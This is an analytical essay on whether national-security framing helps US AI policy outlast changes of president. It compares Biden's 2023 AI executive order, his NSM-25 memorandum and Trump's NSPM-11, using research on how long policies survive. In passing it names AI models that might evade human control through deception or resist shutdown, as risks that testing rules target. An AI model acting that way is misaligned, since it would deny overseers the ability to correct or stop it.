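# National security framing versus safety framing as a strategy for durable AI governance

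## The claim, and what framing and durability mean

AI governance consists of the laws, presidential orders, agency programs and voluntary agreements through which governments influence how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of it is a few years old, and much of it rests on decisions that a new leader can reverse. In the United States, the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025, so each administration inherited AI policies from an opponent. People who want a measure to outlast the government that adopted it have considered, among other things, its framing, meaning the choice of which problem its backers say it solves.

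Proponents of security framing argue that AI measures tied to national security, rivalry with China and critical infrastructure (power grids, water systems, communications) outlast measures tied to safety, rights or ethics. In its strongest form, the claim is that if two measures have the same legal basis, cost and party behind them, the one with a security rationale is more likely to remain effective after the other party takes power.

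Days before Trump's second inauguration, Zach Shaw stated the idea concisely in *The National Security Memo on AI*, writing that national security has traditionally been "a policy space with a significant degree of continuity ..." (Shaw, 2025). He was discussing an October 2024 memorandum in which Biden told defense and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI and manage its risks. Shaw expected Trump to cut its provisions on bias and discrimination first, and to keep or expand those aimed at China. He thought the provisions on testing AI models might survive, partly because of their security focus. But he also gave a reason separate from framing, which was that these provisions placed no mandatory obligations on companies.

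Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, made a similar forecast at a think-tank event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He predicted "far more continuity than not continuity", though he was speaking about his own work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy Biden vs Trump* (2024) found substantial overlap between Trump's and Biden's AI policies from 2017 to 2024, with Biden expanding Trump-era export controls. Buchanan later joined Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, to write *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), an op-ed that presents immediate national security risks as common ground. They asked for tighter controls on chip exports and, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), mandatory safety audits of the most capable models.

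Some advocates turned the forecast into advice. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post written after the 2024 election, urged people working on AI safety to emphasize the goals they shared with the security establishment. For the advice to work, the forecast must be right and the security framing itself must help measures last. Security measures might instead last because they were already popular or cheap, in which case putting a security label on an unpopular measure would help it little.

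### One rule in three framings

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, before releasing them. A drafter could write the duty in any of these ways:

- To keep hostile states and terrorists from using AI to build weapons or attack the power grid, developers shall test each frontier model before release.
- To protect people from AI systems that injure them, discriminate against them or escape human control, developers shall test each frontier model before release.
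- To help businesses adopt AI with confidence and keep the nation's technology ahead, developers shall test each frontier model before release.

The first version has a national security framing, which presents the measure as protection against foreign rivals, attackers, weapons or damage to critical infrastructure. The version about injury and discrimination has a safety framing, which presents the measure as protection for people against harm by AI systems, including accidents, misuse, bias and loss of control (when people can no longer correct, stop or contain a system). The last version has a competitiveness framing, which presents the measure as a way to support innovation, growth or national technological leadership.

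The duty is identically worded in all three texts, but officials still have to decide what to test for. Those working from the security text would test whether a model helps with weapons and hacking, probably using cleared staff and classifying the results. They could ignore a model that unfairly rejects job applicants. Officials working from the competitiveness text would want tests that reassure customers, and would drop any that delayed products without doing so.

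Real policies mix the two framings. Buchanan described the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models with companies' consent, as a source of national security expertise. In the same conversation, he used the history of railroads to argue that safety standards let a technology advance faster. Trump's 2019 order on AI, as Shaw notes, treated safety concerns as barriers to adoption, which makes safety a means to competitiveness.

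The safety framing also covers people who disagree with one another. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, describe a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe from future systems, and "ethicists", who want action on surveillance, working conditions and other present harms. "Security" is also ambiguous. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, AI security means protecting models from hacks, data theft and tampering, which is narrower than protecting a nation.

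### When an issue becomes a matter of survival

In 1998, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of what happens when a security framing succeeds completely. They called it securitization, the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how it works. A speaker with authority says that a danger threatens the existence of something valuable, such as the nation, and calls for urgent action outside the usual rules. If the audience accepts the argument, the government gains permission for secrecy or emergency powers that it would not otherwise have. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real, as long as the audience is persuaded.

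A measure's backers choose how to frame it, but securitization also requires an audience that agrees. The threat doesn't have to be to a country. Scientists who warn that AI could destroy humanity make the same kind of argument on behalf of everyone, so a safety framing can also lead to securitization.

Much security language does not invoke an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a threat logic, with an identifiable enemy and exceptional measures, from a risk logic, in which officials manage possible future harms through precautions and safety margins. They contrast both with ordinary politics, in which people trade one good against another. Applying these categories to 25 texts from American government, scientific organizations and media, they found that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied mainly on the language of risk and regulation, even though it named national security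 as something to protect. A claim about the durability of "security" policy therefore has to specify which logic is involved, because a permanent testing program and an emergency ban may last for different reasons.

### Why security measures might last

Advocates of national security framing most often point to bipartisan support, since an incoming administration has little reason to repeal what its own members wanted. In Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), the defense analyst Josh Wallin observed that Democrats and Republicans agreed about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Vice President JD Vance declined to talk about "AI safety" in Paris in February 2025, but he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. Lawyers at Steptoe concluded that companies should expect stronger national security rules even as other AI rules fell away.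 But agreement on a goal does not protect any particular document. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Roll Call that Trump's team would probably "just pull the plug" on Biden's memorandum and go its own way.

Permanent agencies with large budgets provide another mechanism. The fullest account of it is *National Security and Double Government* (Glennon, 2014), in which the law professor Michael Glennon asked why Barack Obama kept so many of the counterterrorism programs he had criticized as a candidate. Glennon argued that real control lies with several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies, many of whom stay when presidents leave. Of 668,000 civilian employees in the Defense Department and related agencies in 2004, only 247 were political appointees. Glennon put annual security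 spending at around $1 trillion. Officials with careers and missions inside such a system have reasons to defend its programs. In their post after the 2024 election, the advocates drew the practical conclusion that the Defense Department would make a better ally than the Commerce Department, which is poorer and more exposed.

Secrecy may help by lowering political visibility, because opponents cannot campaign against a program they have never heard of. The Cato Institute's *National Security and Double Government*, a review of the book Glennon made from his article, describes Project SHAMROCK, under which the National Security Agency collected nearly all cable traffic entering or leaving the United States for three decades. It is unclear whether any president ordered it or even knew of it. Biden's AI memorandum also had a classified companion, which a participant in a Lawfare discussion the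 next day had not seen. Dull public business can get some of the same protection. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, points to "Secret Congress", bipartisan lawmaking that few voters watch, but thinks it works only for policies that require little political sacrifice. Secrecy can also make the claim harder to test, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a classified program has survived in more than name.

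The remaining mechanism is the political risk of appearing weak. A president who ends a security program gets little credit if nothing happens and heavy blame if an attack follows. The Cato review quotes Obama's former national security adviser James L. Jones, who asked who would want to give up such powers and then, "three weeks later something happens". This risk protects a program best when voters can picture the attack and connect it to the repeal. Few people could say when the lack of a bias audit caused harm, but a sudden, visible AI accident might give a safety rule the same protection.

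A simpler explanation of continuity, which the review attributes to the law professor Jack Goldsmith, is that presidents read the intelligence and decide that their predecessors were right. On that account, a policy lasts because the threat does, and the national security label does nothing to make it more durable.

How much of this applies to AI rules is uncertain. Glennon's main examples are powers the government itself exercises, such as detention, drone strikes and surveillance, and the agencies that use these powers also defend them. A duty to test models falls on private companies, which can lobby against it. Buchanan noted that the Defense Department understood and influenced nuclear, space and early internet technology because it had paid for much of the development, whereas frontier AI is privately funded. Career officials and secrecy will therefore probably do more to preserve the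 military's own AI programs than to preserve rules on what companies may release.

### What a new president can undo

How hard an American measure is to remove depends first on its legal form. A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. A new president can enforce it weakly but needs Congress to repeal it. An executive order or a presidential memorandum is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel either without Congress. The two differ little in practice. Orders are numbered and published in the government's official journal, while memoranda need not be, and national security memoranda may be secret. Shaw adds that a president can leave a memorandum formally in place and quietly tell agency heads to stop carrying it out.

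Agency rules fall in between. An agency writes them under powers Congress has granted, and the rules can bind companies. Undoing a finished rule usually takes a new round of public rulemaking, but work on an unfinished one can simply stop. That happened to a proposed requirement that AI developers report to the Commerce Department, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains. Voluntary agreements last as long as both sides want them. Congress must approve funding separately, so an agency can keep its legal authority but lose the staff to use it.

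Some of the work done under an executive order can outlast it. When Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, pending rules and company reporting halted, but work that agencies had already completed was likely to stay in place unless they replaced it, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

### Four levels of durability

A measure is durable if it survives after a different party or leader takes power. Durability has four levels, because a measure can survive in one respect and disappear in another. In a hypothetical case, a president signs an order founding a Model Testing Office with 40 staff, who check every frontier model for serious risks and publish the results. They count discrimination, resistance to shutdown and help with weapons as serious risks. The next president leaves the order in place but appoints a new director.

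| Level | What has to survive | The office two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The title | Still the Model Testing Office |
| Legal instrument | The order, rule, statute or agreement | The original order is in force |
| Resources | Money, staff and equipment | 12 staff remain |
| Substance | What the measure requires and what officials do | Staff test two models a year, for help with weapons only, and publish nothing |

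Judged by the number of surviving orders, this would be a success, but nothing would remain on discrimination or loss of control, and the provisions on weapons would be weaker than the originals. The reverse can also happen, where the work continues unchanged under a new name. Castro expected something between the two for the US institute. In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025), he predicted that Trump would keep it, perhaps rename it, and move toward "more concrete definitions of harm".

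The words a policy uses are poor evidence of its substance. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms appear near "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest terms were robustness and reliability in American texts, health in European texts, and stability in Chinese texts, where one word means both safety and security.

### The main objections

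Critics dispute both the forecast and the price of acting on it.

- Security policy may be less continuous than the claim assumes, since The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Strategic Consistency and Coherence* (2020) describes American strategy as running in stints of four and eight years.
- Presidents keep ample control over the security agencies, according to *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, which calls Glennon's theory only partly correct.
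- Legal form and sponsorship may matter more than framing, a possibility that statistical studies of policy survival can help to test; *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* advises advocates to insist on co-sponsors from both parties.
- Safety measures can attract both parties too, as when a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill requiring frontier AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*.
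- Policymakers will see through a new label on an old agenda, Leicht argues, so advocates must actually give something up.
- A narrow definition of security may leave out bias and other ethical concerns, as experts warned in Axios.
- Military urgency can weaken the thresholds of acceptable risk that also influence civilian systems, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).
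- Treating AI as a threat from an enemy makes international cooperation harder, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect ordinary risk management to prove more sustainable.

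## Legal form, partisan origin and framing as explanations of why policies last

Political scientists have followed thousands of American programs and presidential orders from adoption to repeal, though almost never with AI in mind. Their work gives an idea of how much a policy's survival depends on its legal form and original supporters, and so how much might be left for framing to explain.

### How many programs survive ten years

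*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) tracked whether every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003 ended or changed form, and what happened to its funding. Terminations and restructurings were common. A program's prospects depended strongly on whether the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since its creation.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik gave their main numbers on a Niskanen Center podcast. During its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of changing form or ending, and a 1 percent chance of being terminated outright. About 15 percent of programs end within 20 years. Those that get through the first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged.

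Suppose 100 programs start in the same year and each has a 4.5 percent risk every year of being changed or terminated. After ten years, about 63 (100 × 0.955¹⁰) are unchanged. A 4 percent risk would leave 66, and a 5 percent risk would leave 60. Since only 1 percent are terminated each year, about 90 still exist after ten years, so about 27 have survived in a different form, a change that a count of surviving titles would miss.

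Suppose instead that a hostile party takes power after four years and the yearly risk doubles from 4.5 to 9 percent, an arbitrary figure used for illustration. About 47 of the 100 policies would then last ten years unchanged (100 × 0.955⁴ × 0.91⁶). If the hostile party lost power after two years and the risk returned to 4.5 percent, about 57 would.

The same arithmetic shows how hard it would be to detect the effect of a label. If a security framing removed all of the extra risk, about 3.2 out of five security programs would last ten years unchanged, against 2.4 out of five others. The gap is less than one program, and luck could easily produce or hide it. Anyone comparing a handful of AI policies therefore has to ask why each one survived, because counting the survivors won't show whether the label mattered.

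Berry and colleagues do not offer a larger comparison either, because they studied only domestic programs and excluded defense and foreign policy.

### What presidents revoke

Most executive orders stay in place, although they are easy to revoke. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had revoked only about a quarter of them. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's.

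These figures overstate how durable executive orders are, because many of the orders counted as surviving had already served their purpose. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once that his White House called obsolete or inactive, all of which had counted as surviving until then.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) applied survival analysis to executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013, estimating how an order's risk of ending in a given year varies with its traits and the political climate. Orders lasted longer if they were issued under divided government, cited a recently passed statute or concerned foreign policy. Thrower's later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, attributes the durability of orders issued amid conflict between the branches to higher quality and wider consensus. On that reading, a president who expects opposition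 writes an order that opponents can accept.

Lowande and Poznansky found mistakes in Thrower's data, including 65 orders listed under the wrong revoking president. Correcting them left the results broadly similar, but adding or dropping control variables could turn an effect from positive to negative. The most robust pattern was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with ideologically.

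The two researchers therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked an order during the next presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11 percent. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the order was issued.

Their own explanation of durability is that some orders have effects nobody can practically reverse. They counted an order as irreversible in this way if it gave away assets, moved or altered property, or assigned property or personnel to a specific purpose. About 41 percent of orders did. Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of these and 30 percent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled grenade launchers, bayonets and tracked armored vehicles that the military had passed to local police. Trump revoked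 Obama's order two years later, but the Defense Department had already scrapped most of the equipment, so the revocation had no practical effect.

Few AI policies are irreversible in that way. An order to test models or write guidance achieves nothing unless officials keep doing the work, and Lowande and Poznansky generally class new task forces and calls for recommendations as easy to undo. Irreversible orders were the majority until the early 1950s but have made up about one in five since Reagan.

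### Subject matter is not framing

Policy area appears in these statistical models only as a background variable. Lowande and Poznansky partly support Thrower's finding that foreign policy orders last longer. In their main model, the odds that a president would revoke a foreign policy order in the next term were about 12 percent lower than for other orders, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they left out Franklin Roosevelt's orders, the difference grew to about 23 percent and became statistically significant. Wartime mattered more. In the main model, orders issued during a war had about 38 percent lower odds of revocation.

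*Between Two Fires* reports that presidents revoked 33 percent and substantively amended 11 percent of 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013. They were less likely to revoke foreign policy orders than others, but more likely to amend them. If the same pattern holds for AI orders with a security rationale, those orders may stay in force while later presidents rewrite what they require.

None of this tests framing directly, because the studies sorted orders by subject. An order about embassy staff counts as foreign policy even if nobody defended it as a security measure, while an order about the domestic power grid might not count even if it discusses foreign attackers at length. Isolating the effect of framing would require comparing orders on the same subject that had different justifications, and these studies did not classify them by justification.

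### Supporters, costs and money

Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that after a law passes, the losing side regroups and attacks it in Congress, the courts and the states. Laws withstand this better if they create groups with a stake in them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide their opponents. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, survived ten years of attacks but lost its penalty for going uninsured and several of its cost controls.

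Patashnik says laws are most vulnerable when their benefits are diffuse and they impose large, immediate losses on particular groups. He also notes that it is hard to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a lot of good. A duty to test frontier models fits both descriptions, because it benefits everyone a little by preventing accidents that nobody will ever see, while a few rich companies bear the cost. Calling it national security does not change who pays. Requiring outside auditors might do more to help the duty last, since the auditors would then have a reason to defend it.

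Partisan origin matters for laws too. Patashnik cites work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed with one party's votes than one backed by half of each party, regardless of the total number of votes.

On the same podcast, Stuart Kasdin reported that programs dependent on yearly appropriations have shorter lives than entitlements or tax breaks, and that science programs, to his surprise, are also short-lived. An AI testing institute with an annual budget has both weaknesses, whatever it is called.

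### Two presidencies and double government

The argument that security policy is especially durable draws on Wildavsky's (1966) claim in *The Two Presidencies* that "The United States has one president, but it has two presidencies", a weaker one in domestic affairs and a stronger one in defense and foreign policy. Between 1948 and 1964, Congress enacted 65 percent of presidents' foreign policy initiatives and 40 percent of their domestic ones.

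Scores of later studies of congressional votes found little sign of such a gap, and Aaron Wildavsky himself eventually called the theory "time and culture bound", a product of the shared values of the 1950s. In *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power*, Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis replied that votes were a poor measure because Congress had delegated much of foreign policy to presidents and no longer voted on it. They examined budgets instead. For foreign and defense agencies, the funding changes Congress enacted from 1969 to 2000 were about 8 percentage points closer to what presidents had requested than they were for domestic agencies.

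But presidential power is distinct from durability and can reduce it. Canes-Wrone and colleagues also examined 407 agencies created between 1946 and 2000 for features that limit a president's control: a commission at the top, a required balance of parties, fixed terms, or a location outside the cabinet and the president's own office. Among domestic agencies, 22 percent had at least two of these features, compared with 12 percent of foreign and defense agencies. A new president thus faces fewer formal obstacles to redirecting a security agency than a domestic one. Other obstacles are informal, and Canes-Wrone and colleagues mention the damage to a country's reputation when it abandons an operation. They also note that interest groups are weaker in foreign policy, which gives Congress less reason to fight the president.

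The entrenched officials in Glennon's theory of double government are a different kind of informal obstacle. Oxford University Press' *From Imperial Presidency to Double Government* (2014) lists Bush policies that Obama continued or expanded, including rendition to third countries, military detention without trial, drone strikes, offensive cyberweapons and the prosecution of whistleblowers. The list covers only one change of president and includes only policies that continued. In his first week, Obama barred the CIA from using coercive interrogation. The *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* points to later decisions on Iran, Israel and Cuba that the White House led in both appearance and reality.

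Even the detentions may be explainable without Glennon's account. Obama ordered the prison at Guantanamo Bay, which then held about 240 people, to be closed within a year. Lowande and Poznansky argue that earlier choices had made this nearly impossible. Bush's officials had paid little attention to collecting evidence that would stand up in court, and defense lawyers could challenge statements obtained by coercion. Other countries were wary of taking the prisoners. The policy survived a president who openly opposed it, for reasons that had little to do with how it was framed.

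Agreement between the parties is easier to measure. In *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan* (Grossmann, 2024), Jordan Tama, who studies Congress and foreign policy, gave figures for how often most Senate Democrats and most Senate Republicans voted together on important issues.

| Decade | Foreign policy | Domestic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 73% | 67% |
| 2010s | 54% | 38% |

Agreement fell in both areas, but faster on domestic policy, so foreign policy's advantage grew from 6 points to 16. Using nearly 3,000 votes since the end of the Cold War, Bryan and Tama likewise found Congress less polarized on international issues than on domestic ones. They add that the parties sometimes agree in opposing the president. American University's *Jordan Tama, Bipartisanship Put to the Test* (2026), a summary of research on Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, concludes that broad and stable agreement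 has become harder to sustain.

For AI, the differences among foreign policy issues matter more than the average. Tama told Grossmann that the parties largely agree on China but are far apart on climate change and immigration, which also cross borders. He says they split over climate change because it centers on government regulation of the economy, where liberals and conservatives have opposing views and opposing lobbies. If he is right, a security framing should help AI measures aimed at China much more than it helps a rule on how American companies must test their products. Legislators would probably still treat the testing rule as regulation.

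### Separating framing from what comes with it

Security measures may outlast safety measures for reasons other than their framing, which would confound a comparison between the two. More security measures may have had support from both parties at the start, which protects a law whatever its subject. Many also bind only government agencies, so no company has reason to lobby for repeal.

Legal form is less clearly a confounder. Cybersecurity and biodefense both have statutes behind them, and Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year to which members can add provisions. But foreign policy in general has come to rely less on statutes. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite data showing that Congress passed 162 foreign policy laws in its 1947–48 session and only 44 in 1995–96. Presidents filled much of the gap with documents that their successors can cancel.

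Advocates of security framing can reasonably reply that the framing may be what persuades the second party to vote for a bill, which then lasts because both parties voted for it. In that case framing works through bipartisan origin, and a researcher who compared only bipartisan bills would wrongly conclude that framing had no effect. Researchers can test this by checking whether both parties supported the bill before it was presented as a security measure. If a bill fails as a safety measure and then gains sponsors as a security measure with its text unchanged, the new sponsors can be attributed to the framing. The framing made no difference if both parties already wanted the bill.

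The grid below places some American measures by framing, legal form and origin.

| Legal form and origin | National security framing | Safety framing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute with votes from both parties | Cybersecurity and biodefense laws | Take It Down Act of 2025, against intimate deepfakes |
| Agency rule or program | Chip export controls, built up under presidents of both parties | The US institute, as founded under Biden |
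| Presidential document from one administration | Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI | Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |

The cybersecurity laws in the top left of the grid survived, while Biden's order in the bottom right was revoked. These measures differ in legal form and origin as well as framing, so comparing them cannot show which of the three mattered. Comparing measures within a column shows the effect of legal form and origin, because the framing is roughly constant.

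The effect of framing is easiest to isolate by comparing policies in the same row, because they share a legal form. Biden's order and memorandum are the closest match, since one president issued both and his successor could cancel either without Congress. However, the order reached private companies, while the memorandum mainly addressed government agencies. Adding Trump's 2019 order on AI would extend the comparison to the competitiveness framing. The top row will be more informative once the presidency has changed hands under the Take It Down Act. Safety statutes outside AI already have a long record. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which imposes heavy duties on private companies in the name of consumer safety, has remained in force under more than a dozen presidents.

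Researchers can avoid the problem of finding matched measures in two other ways. They can compare provisions of a single document, which share an author, a date and a legal form. Shaw made such a comparison in forecasting that Trump would cut the memorandum's passages on bias before those on China. Researchers can also compare an office before and after it is renamed, as the AI institutes in the United States and Britain were. The legal basis may stay the same while the framing changes, but new leaders and priorities often arrive with a new name, and any change in the work could come from them.

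## Biden's AI executive order and his national security memorandum

Biden's two main AI documents were Executive Order 14110 of 2023, framed mainly around safety, and National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of 2024, framed mainly around national security. Trump could cancel both with a signature. He revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, but NSM-25 stayed in force for another 501 days, until he replaced it on June 5, 2026.

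The gap between the two cancellations seems to support the idea that security measures last longer. That support is weaker by Lowande and Poznansky's measure, revocation during the next presidential term, because Trump cancelled both documents in that term. The two documents are also less different than their reputations suggest, since the order had security provisions and much of the memorandum concerned rights.

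### What the order required

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It had eight guiding principles, including safety and security, support for workers, consumer protection, and equity and civil rights. It assigned most of its tasks to government agencies, which had to write guidelines, study risks and report to the president.

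A few provisions applied to private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. They had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behavior. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

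Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duties covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Biden justified these reporting duties on national security grounds, citing the needs of national defense and critical infrastructure. They applied to models that might help people build weapons or launch cyberattacks, or that might evade human control through deception. The national security framing did not protect them. An analysis published before the 2024 election by Brookings, a think tank, reported that conservatives were attacking the order as an abuse of the Defense Production Act. Brookings expected the end of company reporting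 to be the most significant effect of a repeal. Using a defense law to regulate companies seems to have given opponents an extra argument.

### How Trump revoked it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other Biden-era documents in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and AI came up only in the title of Biden's order. Some of the other revoked documents dealt with security, including sanctions on people undermining peace and security in the West Bank and a council on transnational organized crime.

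Trump handled Biden's national security memoranda separately, telling his national security adviser to review all of them and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. Other aides had the same 45 days to recommend more of Biden's ordinary orders for rescission, so the separate review does not by itself suggest deference to security policy. In both areas, Trump did not revoke most of Biden's directives immediately.

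Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. He told aides to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. That review should have covered NSM-25, because Biden had written the memorandum to fulfill a section of the order. NSM-25 therefore remained in force after two reviews that began in Trump's first week, although it is unclear what the reviewers recommended.

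Biden's executive order required rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. He based this requirement on a national emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Trump revoked the order and dropped this use of the emergency, but in March 2025 he told Congress that the emergency itself remained in effect.

### What the memorandum contained

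NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave agencies more than 80 required tasks, according to Shaw. Biden wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, have the security agencies use frontier models, and shape international rules. He declared it a "national security priority" to help skilled foreign AI workers enter the country. He also told officials to look for foreign threats to American AI companies and to consider whether deals would expose AI secrets when screening foreign investments.

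The memorandum divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The US institute became the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and it had 180 days to seek to test at least two models before their release. Its tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and "system autonomy", along with discrimination and privacy where appropriate. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would help develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. A senior Biden official quoted in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute.

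A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), governed the security agencies' own use of AI and prohibited nine uses. Some of the bans largely repeated existing law, such as those on using AI to unlawfully suppress speech or disadvantage people because of race or religion. Others went further, barring agencies from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, inferring political identity from biometric data alone, or removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

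The framework also classed some uses as "high-impact", such as using biometrics to track people in real time or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for these purposes, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, look for harmful bias and train the operators. Where practicable, people who had not developed the system also had to evaluate it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", as CSIS explains, but had to review every waiver annually. The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

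### How much of it agencies carried out

The 501 days that NSM-25 formally remained in force are weak evidence of durability if agencies stopped following it in early 2025. It was easy to let the memorandum lapse quietly because Biden signed it 88 days before leaving office, so even its 90-day deadlines fell under Trump. The first model tests and the framework's safeguards were due by April 22, 2025.

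Some of the work was probably done by then. Shaw expected Biden's White House to finish its recommendations on intelligence priorities before the inauguration, and the US institute already had testing agreements with companies. It is unclear how many of the remaining tasks agencies completed.

Trump's own account is ambiguous about whether officials were still following NSM-25 when he replaced it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet justifying the replacement, said NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates", which would imply that they were. But the same fact sheet praised agreements, announced in May 2026 while NSM-25 was still in force, to put eight companies' AI systems on the military's classified networks. Agencies may have found the safeguards easy to meet, waived them or disregarded them.

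The records the framework required could help show whether departments kept applying it. Departments had to keep public lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories they added, and to catalogue their high-impact uses. If they kept doing so through 2025, officials were probably applying at least part of the framework. If they stopped soon after the inauguration, only the legal instrument remained in place for 501 days.

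### What NSPM-11 kept, dropped and added

Trump's replacement memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The new memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial and open-source technology, assurance and accountability.

Trump kept several of Biden's aims. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their organizations use AI, and that use must respect civil liberties. Agencies must still recruit AI specialists, obtain more computing power and help companies protect their models from theft. There is again a classified annex. Trump also ordered research on "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This preserves some of the earlier concern with loss of control, but applies it to systems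 the security agencies use.

NSPM-11 drops the provisions on skilled immigration and Biden's aim of building global norms for AI. It also gives no role to the Commerce Department, which is not among its recipients. Instead, the NSA and the intelligence director are to write standard testing methods. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described this change as bringing testing "in-house" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz.

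Most of NSPM-11's additions concern speed and supply. Agencies must be able to quickly bring in the newest models from several companies, and share data and models with one another. Trump ordered a training curriculum, a reserve of outside AI experts and plans for a test range. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. NSPM-11 also has clauses meant to stop contractors from disabling AI systems the military relies on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the overall change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

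### Continuity or the removal of rights protections

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in the same article as Nguyen that the new memorandum showed "more continuity than change" beneath the rhetoric. He pointed to its emphasis on human responsibility, which experts from both parties had long supported, and noted that officials already expected to update Directive 3000.09. He mainly doubted whether Trump's White House would carry out the accountability provisions.

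The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was much harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that Trump had removed a framework of concrete prohibitions and safeguards without replacing it. It also criticized the references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

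Horowitz's reading fits the general principles and most of the programs, while EPIC's fits the operating rules. NSPM-11 prohibits censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal considered these prohibitions among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy document, but found no dedicated oversight or reporting arrangement to enforce them. NSPM-11 also lacks the framework's specific bans on automated immigration decisions and on removing humans from nuclear decisions, and it doesn't list steps an agency must complete before a high-impact use.

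EPIC's post does not mention that Trump also ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, due by September 3, 2026. A policy with comparable bans and checks would restore much of what EPIC said was missing. Judged on NSPM-11 alone, EPIC has the stronger argument about rights. Nguyen proposed that Congress write the accountability rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, so that a later president could not remove them with another memorandum.

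### How Shaw's predictions turned out

NSPM-11 makes it possible to check Shaw's forecasts for each part of NSM-25.

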